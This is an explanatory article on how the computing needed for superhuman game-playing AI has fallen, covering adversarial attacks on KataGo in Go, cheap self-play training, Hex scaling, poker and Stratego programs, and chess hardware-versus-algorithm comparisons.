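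Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days on V100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, though a later, higher estimate for KataGo lowers the share to 10%. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that much computing, but people can copy the strategy for free. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost always be enough for a human professional to win. Other players have since used the same strategy to beat several more programs.

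### Have the fixes held?

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its training games from positions with these rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether new attackers could get around the fix:

| KataGo network | Attack | Attacker's share of KataGo's training compute | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
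|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the fix | Ring | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | New ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

In a new kind of attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. After the developers added examples of this attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. Adapting an older attacker into the one that beat the May 2024 network then took only 293 GPU-days. A human expert could also copy these newer attacks.

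More search helps, but small machines are too slow to do enough of it. At the speeds used above, 65,536 visits would take 23 seconds per move on a good home PC, about four minutes on the laptop and six hours on the phone. Even with that much search, the May 2024 network lost more than half its games. Beating a professional who plays normally takes much less search, so a device can be superhuman in ordinary games and still lose to someone who knows the trick.

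Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final version usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, which was new to it, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo in normal play. The original version beat it in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 rating points. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, which limited how many rounds the team could run.

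For the other defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the flaw came from the way convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points. The transformer reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but a retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against it even when the transformer used 65,536. The team suspects self-play itself, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn about such rings. They did not attack the larger, stronger 28-block networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024.

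## Did training a superhuman Go program become cheap as well?

Training a superhuman Go program once took thousands of processors, but one consumer graphics card can now probably do it in a few months. Self-play training takes a lot of computation because the program plays millions of games against itself and searches before every move. A game of Go often lasts more than 250 moves. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, searched 1,600 positions per move, so a single game could take about 400,000 passes through its neural network.

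### What the first runs cost

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compares KataGo's training with that of three earlier programs:

| Program | Hardware | Length of run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers | Over a year | About ten times KataGo's computation |
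| KataGo, 2019 | About 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

The time for Leela Zero comes from Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a 2019 blog post with the same title as Wu's paper.

AlphaZero's total training compute is uncertain. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) puts it at roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or about 170 TPU-years. Both papers cite DeepMind's 2018 article. On 5,000 TPUs, training would take three days by Wu's figure and about 12½ days by the higher one.

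ELF OpenGo is a better comparison for KataGo than AlphaZero, which trained on a different kind of chip and which DeepMind never released. KataGo and ELF OpenGo both trained on V100s and ended with networks of the same size. Both are public, so Wu could play them against each other. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both sides searched 1,600 positions per move, and 254 of 400 when both had 7.5 seconds per move on one GPU.

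The 74 GPU-years is about 53 times as much as the 1.4. Wu also estimated the computation by counting passes through each network and weighting them by the network's size, which roughly removes differences in hardware and engineering. That also gave a factor of about 50. The totals cover only the main runs, not the experiments that led up to them.

### How KataGo learned faster

A program like AlphaZero has to learn which moves are worth considering and which player is winning. It can learn about moves from every turn of a game, provided the search is long enough to improve on the network's own guess, so long searches help. It learns to judge positions from the game's result, and because each game has only one, playing many quick games helps.

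KataGo's compromise, called playout cap randomization, was to search a random quarter of its moves fully and the rest briefly. At first the full searches had 600 visits and the brief ones 100, for an average of

0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 visits per move

KataGo could therefore finish about 2.7 times as many games as it would have by searching every move fully with the same computation. It recorded only the fully searched moves for training, but still got two thirds as many of them as it would have by searching every move fully.

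Wu also changed how KataGo explores. Self-play programs add random noise to the network's move probabilities so they sometimes try moves they would otherwise ignore. But a good move can look bad on its first visit and never get another. Once KataGo has tried a move, it gives that move at least √(2*PN*) visits, where *P* is the move's probability after the noise and *N* is the total number of visits so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets at least three or four visits out of 600. Most moves that get these extra visits are bad, and AlphaZero's method would train the network to repeat them. KataGo therefore removes the extra visits from the training data unless the search found the move worthwhile, a step called policy target pruning.

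Global pooling takes averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them into the network's calculations for each point, so information can cross the board without passing through many layers.

The remaining techniques give the network more to learn from. It predicts the opponent's next move, the final score and who will own each point at the end. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of the points shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not. The network also receives some Go knowledge as input, such as how many empty points border a group and whether a player can capture it by a forced sequence called a ladder.

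To measure what each technique contributed, Wu trained versions of KataGo without it for about two days:

| Technique removed | Specific to Go? | Rating points lost | Extra training needed to reach the same strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | No | 87 | 37% |
| Forced visits and policy target pruning | No | 53 | 25% |
| Global pooling | No | 176 | 60% |
| Predicting the opponent's move | No | 74 | 30% |
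| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 190 | 65% |
| Go knowledge in the input, and faster endings | Yes | 161 | 55% |

These savings multiply to a factor of about 9.1, with about 3.6 from the four general techniques and about 2.6 from the two specific to Go. Multiplying them assumes that the techniques do not overlap, which Wu did not test.

The tests leave a factor of five or six unexplained. Wu suspects that the techniques help more in longer runs and that some of the difference comes from engineering. Starting with a small network likely helped too. Each pass through it took a twenty-fourth as much computation as a pass through the final network, according to Wu's rough formula for computation, and KataGo did not switch to the final size until day seven or eight. Wu did not measure this effect separately.

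### Can one graphics card do it?

According to the guide published with KataGo, a well-tuned run on one top consumer GPU "could possibly" produce a superhuman program within a few months. By an estimate in an older version of the guide, KataGo's own training first reached that level after perhaps three to six days on about 28 GPUs. That is 84 to 168 GPU-days, or about three to five and a half months on a single V100 or a consumer card of similar speed.

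The project's earlier runs support this estimate. According to KataGo's account of its training history, a seven-day run in February 2019 on up to 35 V100s reached a level "up to just barely superhuman". The 19-day run surpassed that level after three and a half days on at most 28 GPUs, or about 98 GPU-days.

Hung-Tse Lin has since used many of KataGo's methods to train a Go engine called Sayuri on a single RTX 4080. Lin, writing as CGLemon in *Sayuri*, reports that three months of training produced a stronger program than KataGo's 19-day run did, with about 250 times less computation than ELF OpenGo used. KataGo's program had beaten ELF OpenGo, which had beaten leading professionals, so if Lin's comparison is right, one consumer GPU was enough to train a superhuman Go program.

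The evidence for Sayuri's strength is Lin's own, though it has some support from a later run, in which a 15-block network already beat an early 20-block version of ELF OpenGo, according to Sayuri's release notes. Some of the time saved came from hardware, because the RTX 4080 is a newer card than the V100.

Hobbyists training on smaller boards found that a small computer was not enough by itself. *Training an AlphaGo Zero-like algorithm with limited hardware on 7x7 boards* (cody2007, 2020) describes about two months of training on two GPUs, which produced a program roughly as strong as GNU Go, an old program much weaker than professionals. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, replied that he could train a strong seven-by-seven network in a day on one V100. He pointed out that cody2007 had not given White any points to compensate for moving second, so Black won most games and the network learned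 little from the results. In the same discussion, Igor Polyakov reported that a few months of training with KataGo's code had produced a superhuman program for nine-by-nine Go.

Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher, recently rebuilt AlphaGo. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), he estimated that a few thousand dollars of rented computing could now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. He credited AI coding tools as well as cheaper training.

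### Self-play chess for $43

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program trained from random play in two and a half days on eight RTX 4070 SUPER cards, or 20 GPU-days. The program played 3.25 million games against itself. Renting the machine cost $43.20, not counting development and testing.

With 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds on one of those cards, the program scored 53% against Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 nodes per move. Braun converts this score to a rating of 3251 on an engine scale. Engine and human scales differ, but the program is probably superhuman, since its rating is almost 450 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2804. Without search, its rating was only 1658.

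Braun tried a version of playout cap randomization, which mixes full and brief searches, and dropped it. The full searches had 600 visits and the brief ones 150, so the brief ones took up 43% of the search work but produced none of the main training examples for choosing moves. Go developers accept a similar tradeoff because Go games are long, so each result takes a lot of computation. Braun's chess games averaged about 104 plies, so each result already took fairly little. Mixing the two kinds of search also used the GPUs less efficiently, because too few searches were still running after the brief ones finished.

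Other methods from KataGo worked better. Starting with a small network succeeded repeatedly, and the final program also kept global pooling, forced visits and policy target pruning. Braun did not measure how much most of these methods strengthened the program. Much of the work went into speed. For example, 8-bit arithmetic made the final network 39% faster during self-play.

### How strength grows with training

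Jones's experiments with Hex show how much stronger programs become when the same training method uses more computation. In Hex, players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones used boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine and saved 2,800 snapshots of the programs as they trained. On each board size, every snapshot played every other snapshot 1,024 times.

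Jones set perfect play at a rating of zero, so weaker programs have negative ratings. Between random and perfect play, the best rating reached with *C* arithmetic operations of training on a board of width *n* was about

Elo = 510 × log₁₀ *C* − 430*n* − 4400

On a nine-by-nine board, the formula reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10^16 operations (log₁₀ *C* = 16.2). Jones's fastest program came close to that point in just under three hours on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. An eight-by-eight board needs a seventh as much computation.

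Each tenfold increase in training adds about 500 points. Doubling the training adds about 150, enough to win roughly two thirds of games against the less trained program. Jones found no sudden jumps, and curves fitted to results on small boards predicted the results on larger ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that an earlier study found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

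If the pattern continued, perfect play on an 11-by-11 board would take 49 times as much computation as on a nine-by-nine board, or about six days on the same card. Jones could not have checked this, because the program that served as the standard of perfect play plays perfectly only on boards up to nine-by-nine.

### Trading training for play

Jones found that ten times as much training reduces the compute needed for play fifteenfold. At that rate, if a nine-by-nine Hex network has to search 225 nodes per move to reach a certain strength, a network of the same size could reach it with 15 nodes after ten times the training and with one node after a hundred times. Halving the playing compute takes about 1.8 times as much training.

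Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much people use the program. Suppose training takes three hours on a graphics card and each move then takes one second on the same card. Training for 30 hours instead would cut each move to a fifteenth of a second. The extra 27 hours pay for themselves after

97,200 seconds ÷ 14/15 of a second saved per move ≈ 104,000 moves

That is about 2,600 games if the program makes 40 moves in each. One person might never play that many, but a thousand users would reach that total in fewer than three games each. The extra training is worthwhile immediately for someone whose phone can't search 225 nodes in a reasonable time.

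KataGo's records allow a rough check in Go. In its 2020 run, a 20-block network rose from 959 rating points after 15½ days to 1529 after 117 days, with the same number of visits per move. By then the project had used about 11 times as many GPU-days. According to the website for KataGo's current training run, doubling a program's speed may add roughly 150 to 250 points, so the 570-point gain was equivalent to making the program about five to 14 times faster. Increasing training 11-fold therefore helped about as much as a similar increase in playing speed, a somewhat smaller benefit than in Hex. This estimate is loose because larger networks generated many of the later training games and the figure for doubling speed comes from newer versions of KataGo.

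Training the strongest Go programs still takes far more computation than most hobbyists have. KataGo's 2020 training run lasted 157 days and used about 18 GPU-years, 13 times as much as its 19-day run in 2019. Since November 2020, 1,520 volunteers have continued the training by contributing 106 million games, about 25 times as many as KataGo played in the 2019 run. In August 2026 the project began switching its self-play to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks.

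## Did poker and other games with hidden information follow?

Poker AI moved from a supercomputer to a single server in two years. In January 2017, Libratus became the first program to beat top specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It used about 15 million processor core-hours in training and 1,400 cores in play, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where its developers worked. Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019, used 12,400 core-hours and 28 cores. The reduction in computing came almost entirely from new algorithms. Poker needed its own algorithms because the search methods used in chess and Go fail when players can't see each other's cards.

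### Why hidden cards change the problem

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise. In the no-limit game, a raise can be as large as all the player's chips.

A chess program can score a position without knowing how the players reached it. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes about the bettor's cards, which depends on how the bettor would have played other cards. If a player bets only with the best hands, everyone else will fold, so good players have to bluff sometimes, and unpredictably.

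Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move is worth exactly zero on average. A program that looks one move ahead and uses these values sees three equally good moves, so it might always play rock. The opponent could then switch to paper and win every time:

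| Program's strategy | If the opponent plays rock | If the opponent plays paper | If the opponent plays scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Each move a third of the time | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players take turns going first. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

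### Learning from regret

Most strong poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to approach an equilibrium. The program plays against itself and, after each hand, calculates what every alternative action would have earned. An action's regret is the running total of how much more it would have earned than the program's average result. The program then chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions with negative regret.

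Suppose a player reaches the same decision twice, with the same cards. The opponent turns out to have a weak hand the first time and a strong one the second. The results are in chips:

| | Fold | Call | Raise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first time | 33% | 33% | 33% | |
| Result | −2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| Regret afterwards | −3 | 0 | +3 | |
| Probability, second time | 0% | 0% | 100% | |
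| Result | −2 | −4 | −7 | −7 |
| Regret afterwards | +2 | +3 | +3 | |
| Probability, third time | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | |

After the first hand, the regret for raising is 4 − 1 = 3, so the program is certain to raise on the next one. This time folding would have been 5 chips better, so the regret for folding rises from −3 to +2 and the program starts mixing its actions. The strategy keeps changing, but in a two-player game its average over all the hands approaches an equilibrium.

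Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to visit even once. Developers therefore run CFR on a simplified game that allows only some bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. For the last betting round, Libratus's developers sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. The strategy that CFR produces for the whole game is called a blueprint.

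A blueprint alone is too coarse to beat the best players. When Libratus reached the third betting round, it calculated a finer strategy for the remaining play, considering every possible hand separately. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* how they kept this search from creating new weaknesses. In the calculation, the opponent can either play against the new strategy or take the payoff that the blueprint predicted. The new strategy therefore has to hold the opponent to about that payoff or less, whatever cards the opponent has. When the opponent made a bet of an unusual size, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included.

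### How Pluribus saved so much computation

Whenever Libratus searched, it searched to the end of the hand, which took too much computation in the first two betting rounds. In those rounds it relied on a very detailed precomputed strategy, called a blueprint, and computing the blueprint took most of the effort.

Pluribus stops its search earlier. At that point, each player chooses among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. Pluribus looks for a strategy that works well whichever ones the others choose, as the 40-40-20 mix does in the rock-paper-scissors example. Because the search can start early in a hand, Pluribus needs the blueprint mainly for the first betting round, and the blueprint can be much rougher after that.

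The training algorithm also improved. In early training, Pluribus gives more weight to recent hands, so mistakes from its first random games lose influence sooner. It also skips clearly bad actions in 95% of training rounds. Libratus had used a similar shortcut, which made its training about three times as fast.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained the Pluribus blueprint in eight days on a 64-core server and estimated that renting the computing would cost $144. At the same price per core-hour, Libratus's training would have cost about $174,000. The paper reports 12,400 core-hours for Pluribus, which is consistent with eight days on 64 cores. Fortune (2019) reported 128,400, which would have taken 84 days on the same server.

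Pluribus played on a modest server, using two processors and less than 128 GB of memory, though that was still more memory than an ordinary laptop had. It took about 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals play.

Pluribus used about 1,200 times less computation for training than Libratus, and 50 times fewer cores during play. Better processors can explain very little of this reduction, because Pluribus played on an Intel design from 2014 that was on sale before Libratus's match.

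### A fairer comparison

Libratus and Pluribus played different games, so the factor of 1,200 doesn't measure the difference in computing needed to reach the same strength. Six-player poker is harder in theory, but nobody has reported how well Pluribus would do against Libratus in a two-player game.

Modicum, a program from 2018, allows a closer comparison because it plays the same two-player game as Libratus. Brown, Sandholm and Amos trained it for 700 core-hours and ran it on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory, about what a laptop has. Both programs played Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker championship. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand:

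| Program | Training | Blueprint alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | 15 million core-hours | −8 (±15) | +63 (±28) |
| Modicum | 700 core-hours | −57 (±13) | +6 (±5) |

Search added about 60 to 70 points to each program. Libratus still led by about 57 points, and professional poker players consider a win rate of 50 sizeable. Brown and colleagues accept that Modicum is probably weaker, so its 21,000-fold reduction in training came with a real loss of strength.

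Baby Tartanian8 is a better comparison for Modicum. It took about 2 million core-hours to train, nearly 2,900 times as many as Modicum, yet Modicum was slightly stronger. Modicum needed less training partly because it does some of the work during play, when a laptop processor can handle it, while Baby Tartanian8 only looks up its moves in a stored table.

The factor of 1,200 for Pluribus is therefore believable only as a rough estimate of what better algorithms achieved. A year before Pluribus, Modicum had already used better algorithms to play strong two-player poker on laptop-class hardware.

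### How convincing were the matches?

Luck has a large effect on poker results, so the number of hands matters as much as the win rate. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, and all but Libratus's result include a correction for luck:

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Win rate, in thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 (±40) |
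| Libratus, 2017 | Four two-player specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 (±77) |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at the table, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 (±49) |
| Pluribus, 2019 | One professional against five copies | 10,000 | 32 (±29) |

The evidence is strongest for Libratus. Its four opponents played for 20 days and split $200,000 based on their results. The p-value, the probability of a win at least this large if the program were no better than its opponents, was 0.0002. That calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match. Each night, Libratus's computers worked out better replies to up to three of the bet sizes its opponents had been using.

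The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its main result had a p-value of 0.028, but Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was winning. A test that also allowed for it losing would have given about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The second experiment, against Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, supports the first with a p-value of 0.014, although Ferguson's own loss was too small to rule out luck. Together, the experiments suggest that Pluribus was probably stronger than the professionals, but by an uncertain margin.

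### DeepStack on one graphics card

DeepStack beat professionals a few weeks before Libratus did, and it ran on a single consumer graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that the program solved each decision in under five seconds. It averaged three seconds per action over the match, compared with 15 for its opponents, some of whom were playing several games at once.

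At every decision, the program solves a small part of the game from scratch rather than storing a strategy for the whole game. It looks ahead to the end of the betting round. Beyond that point, neural networks estimate what each possible hand is worth, given both players' likely cards. This cuts the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces it again to about 10^7, which is small enough for the graphics card.

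The claim about playing hardware is correct, but training DeepStack took a lot of computation. To produce examples for one of its networks, the developers solved ten million random poker situations on a cluster with 6,144 cores. That took 175 core-years, or about 1.5 million core-hours, and another network took half a GPU-year. DeepStack's networks needed this much computation because they had to learn values for any combination of beliefs the players might have, whereas Modicum only has to estimate how a few opposing strategies would do against one blueprint.

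DeepStack's opponents were also weaker than Libratus's. They were professionals but not specialists in the two-player game, and only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm point out that nobody showed it could beat the best earlier programs. It was at least hard to exploit. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand. One method found ways to win more than three big blinds per hand from several leading programs, but it lost to DeepStack.

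### Stratego for less than $8,000

Stratego is a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. Hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, too many for methods that track every hand an opponent might hold.

DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three among Stratego players on the Gravon website in 2022. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, said in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he would expect it to do very well at the world championship. It played people at the 2023 championship, winning 19 games and losing nine, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

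*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he played the games over three weeks, which gave him time to look for weaknesses.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
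|---|---|---|
| Hardware for training | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then four for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million–$4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Practice games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |

Ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies in a game like this. The program learns to beat a common strategy, then the counter-strategy, and so on. Ataraxos's developers reduced this cycling by penalising strategies that became too predictable. They made the penalty strong and the learning steps large at first, then reduced both together. During play, a second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program tests its moves against many such guesses.

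Ataraxos cost roughly 400 to 550 times less to train than DeepNash, but only part of that saving came from better algorithms. Ataraxos learned more efficiently, so it needed about 34 times fewer games. The remaining factor of 11 to 16 came partly from newer chips and a fast game simulator written for GPUs. DeepNash's training cost is an estimate, based partly on what one of its developers remembered. Sokota and colleagues asked for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

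Ataraxos played Niemeijer at Stratego on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and took about 1.26 seconds per move. A shorter search took 0.26 seconds and was rated about 50 Elo points lower. On a home graphics card a tenth as fast, that search would take 2.6 seconds, within the three free seconds that players get for each move online. Superhuman Stratego on a home computer looks feasible if the card has enough memory, but no one has reported such a match.

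Programs have also surpassed the best human players in other games with a lot of hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

A program that plays a video game on a desktop computer can still require enormous computing power to train. In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a program that beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind trained a league of competing agents for 14 days, using 16 TPUs per agent. The final program ran on a single desktop GPU.

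The early AlphaStar had an advantage unrelated to hardware, because it could take in every visible unit at once, while people have to move a camera around the map. MaNa later beat a version that had to use the camera, though that version had trained for only seven days. DeepMind (2019) then trained a new version under conditions closer to a human player's, with a camera and stricter limits on how fast it could act. The Register (2019) put its training at 384 TPUs for 44 days, which would have cost about $3.2 million at Google's public prices.

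OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side game Dota 2, needed an even longer run. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports 770 petaflop/s-days of training over ten months, or about 6.7 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. A graphics card that sustained 100 trillion operations per second would take 21 years to do the same work. In April 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0.

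Two games are weak evidence that a program will stay ahead of people. Brown and Sandholm observed that people learned to beat the StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs as they gained experience against them. They suggested that this might be because the training methods do not guarantee an equilibrium. KataGo's weakness against ring attacks in Go is a similar problem.

A recent program for Generals.io, a simpler real-time game than StarCraft II, took far less training. Players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four GPUs. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. Real-time play with hidden information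 therefore no longer always requires a large cluster, though this result doesn't show that StarCraft II could now be mastered with as little hardware.

### Poker programs and online play

Anyone can download Stockfish or KataGo, but the developers of Libratus and Pluribus did not release their code. They judged that the risks outweighed the benefits because people play poker for money. They did publish pseudocode for the main components, and Modicum, a strong poker program, had already run on a four-core processor.

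Online poker rooms therefore cannot rely on hardware prices to keep strong programs out. At a table with a $1 big blind, Pluribus's win rate of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand would earn back its $144 training cost in 3,000 hands, before the room's fees. Playing that many hands would take about 33 hours at the speed of professional play. Most online opponents are also weaker than the professionals Pluribus faced. Building the program would cost a skilled developer much more than the computing.

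A program can play as a bot or advise a person during a hand. Players call such advice real-time assistance, and it is harder for a poker room to detect because a person still clicks the buttons. DeepStack was already fast enough to give this kind of advice in 2016. It needed about three seconds per action, so a player could have consulted it and still acted faster than its human opponents did on average.

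## How much of the gain came from algorithms and how much from hardware?

Between 2013 and 2021, better software improved chess engines as much as a 32-fold increase in computing power would have, while good desktop processors became only about eight times faster. But hardware contributed more than software to making a home computer able to match the champion program of 1995. Both results can be right because extra speed helps a weak engine much more than a strong one.

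### What a doubling of speed is worth

Hippke, a member of the forum LessWrong, wrote the 2020 essay *Measuring hardware overhang*, which tested Stockfish 8 at lower and lower speeds. A year later, Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, published the method and figures of a second run. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 on an engine list, searching about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played it against a copy with half the thinking time, then halved the time again and repeated the match, through 12 halvings. The discussion also included figures from a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a 2013 engine:

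| Positions per move, before and after halving | Points lost by Stockfish 8 | Points lost by Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million to 8 million | 14 | – |
| 8 million to 4 million | 20 | – |
| 4 million to 2 million | 28 | 79 |
| 2 million to 1 million | 35 | 93 |
| 1 million to 512,000 | 108 | 115 |
| 512,000 to 256,000 | 67 | 134 |
| 256,000 to 128,000 | 53 | 136 |
| 128,000 to 64,000 | 175 | 156 |
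| 64,000 to 32,000 | 86 | 179 |
| 32,000 to 16,000 | 277 | 208 |
| 16,000 to 8,000 | 201 | 237 |
| 8,000 to 4,000 | 335 | 280 |

The position counts are rounded, and Stockfish's were up to 9% higher. Both engines lose far more when the position count is halved at the bottom of the table than at the top. Ken Thompson had seen the first signs of this with Belle.

How quickly the gains shrink is less certain. Hippke played only 100 games per match in the first half of the experiment and 1,000 in the second, and the Stockfish results are much noisier than Houdini's. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from Stockfish's developers, includes a 1,000-game match in which one copy of the engine had eight times as much time as the other and won by 218 points. Hippke's top three halvings cover roughly the same range of search but add up to only 62 points.

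The choice of openings may explain part of the difference. Hippke used no opening book, so the engines probably began every game from the standard starting position, where strong engines often draw. The developers started their games from a range of openings.

The gain from faster hardware also depends on the software. In very fast games, the developers found that a fifth more thinking time added about 40 points to Stockfish 11 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15. Moving from version 11 to version 15 and adding the extra time gained 421 points in total. Hardware's share of that total is about 40 points if the extra time is added before the software upgrade and about 25 if it is added afterward, so there is no uniquely correct split.

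### Christiano's two-way test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to measure this interaction and offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a convincing result. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers write engines for the machines they expect people to use. According to Hippke, almost all engines before about 1996 either could not use several processor cores or used them inefficiently. Modern engines use many cores and large hash tables, which would have been little use on a 1995 PC.

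The test takes an old engine and a new one, each among the best of its time, and asks two questions:

- With the old engine on its original hardware, how little computing power does the new engine need to beat it?
- With the new engine on modern hardware, how much computing power does the old engine need to beat it?

Suppose the new engine can win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to win. Better software then reduces the hardware needed at the old level of play by a factor of 100. The factor of 10,000 at the new level also includes the benefit of adapting the software to bigger machines. Christiano warned that the estimate at the old level would be too low if programmers had stopped trying to improve play on slow computers.

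Christiano asked that the new engine use no more memory than the old machine had. He also wanted to leave out opening books and endgame tables if producing them took more computing than the old engine's programmers could have used.

### New engines on old computers

Hippke's 2020 experiment largely showed how much of the gain came from algorithms. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level when slowed to about 68 million instructions per second, and a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 ran at about 70 million. The 2021 version used Stockfish's measured speed on old processors and estimated that PC hardware could have run it at Kasparov's level by about 1997. The PC programs that existed then were weaker, and PC programs reached that level only around 2006.

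The earlier date fits Hippke's figures better. According to the 2021 results, Stockfish 8 needs to search about 83,000 positions per move to play at 2850. Hippke matched speeds to years by assuming about 200,000 positions per second in 2000 and 100 million in 2022, which implies about 86,000 per second in 1997. The 1997 date therefore assumes only about one second per move. The engine list behind the ratings allows 22.5 seconds, so 3,700 positions per second are enough, and Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200.

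Neither version reproduced an old PC exactly. The 2020 experiment kept memory constant, although PCs in the 1990s had much less of it. Hippke thought this made a difference of only a few points. Stockfish's developers later found that version 15.1 lost 48 points in one-minute games and 95 in four-minute games when they cut its hash table to one megabyte. The loss on a 486 would probably be smaller, because an engine that searches only 83,000 positions per move fills its table more slowly. Rewriting Stockfish for an old processor might also make it several times faster, which would push the date back further.

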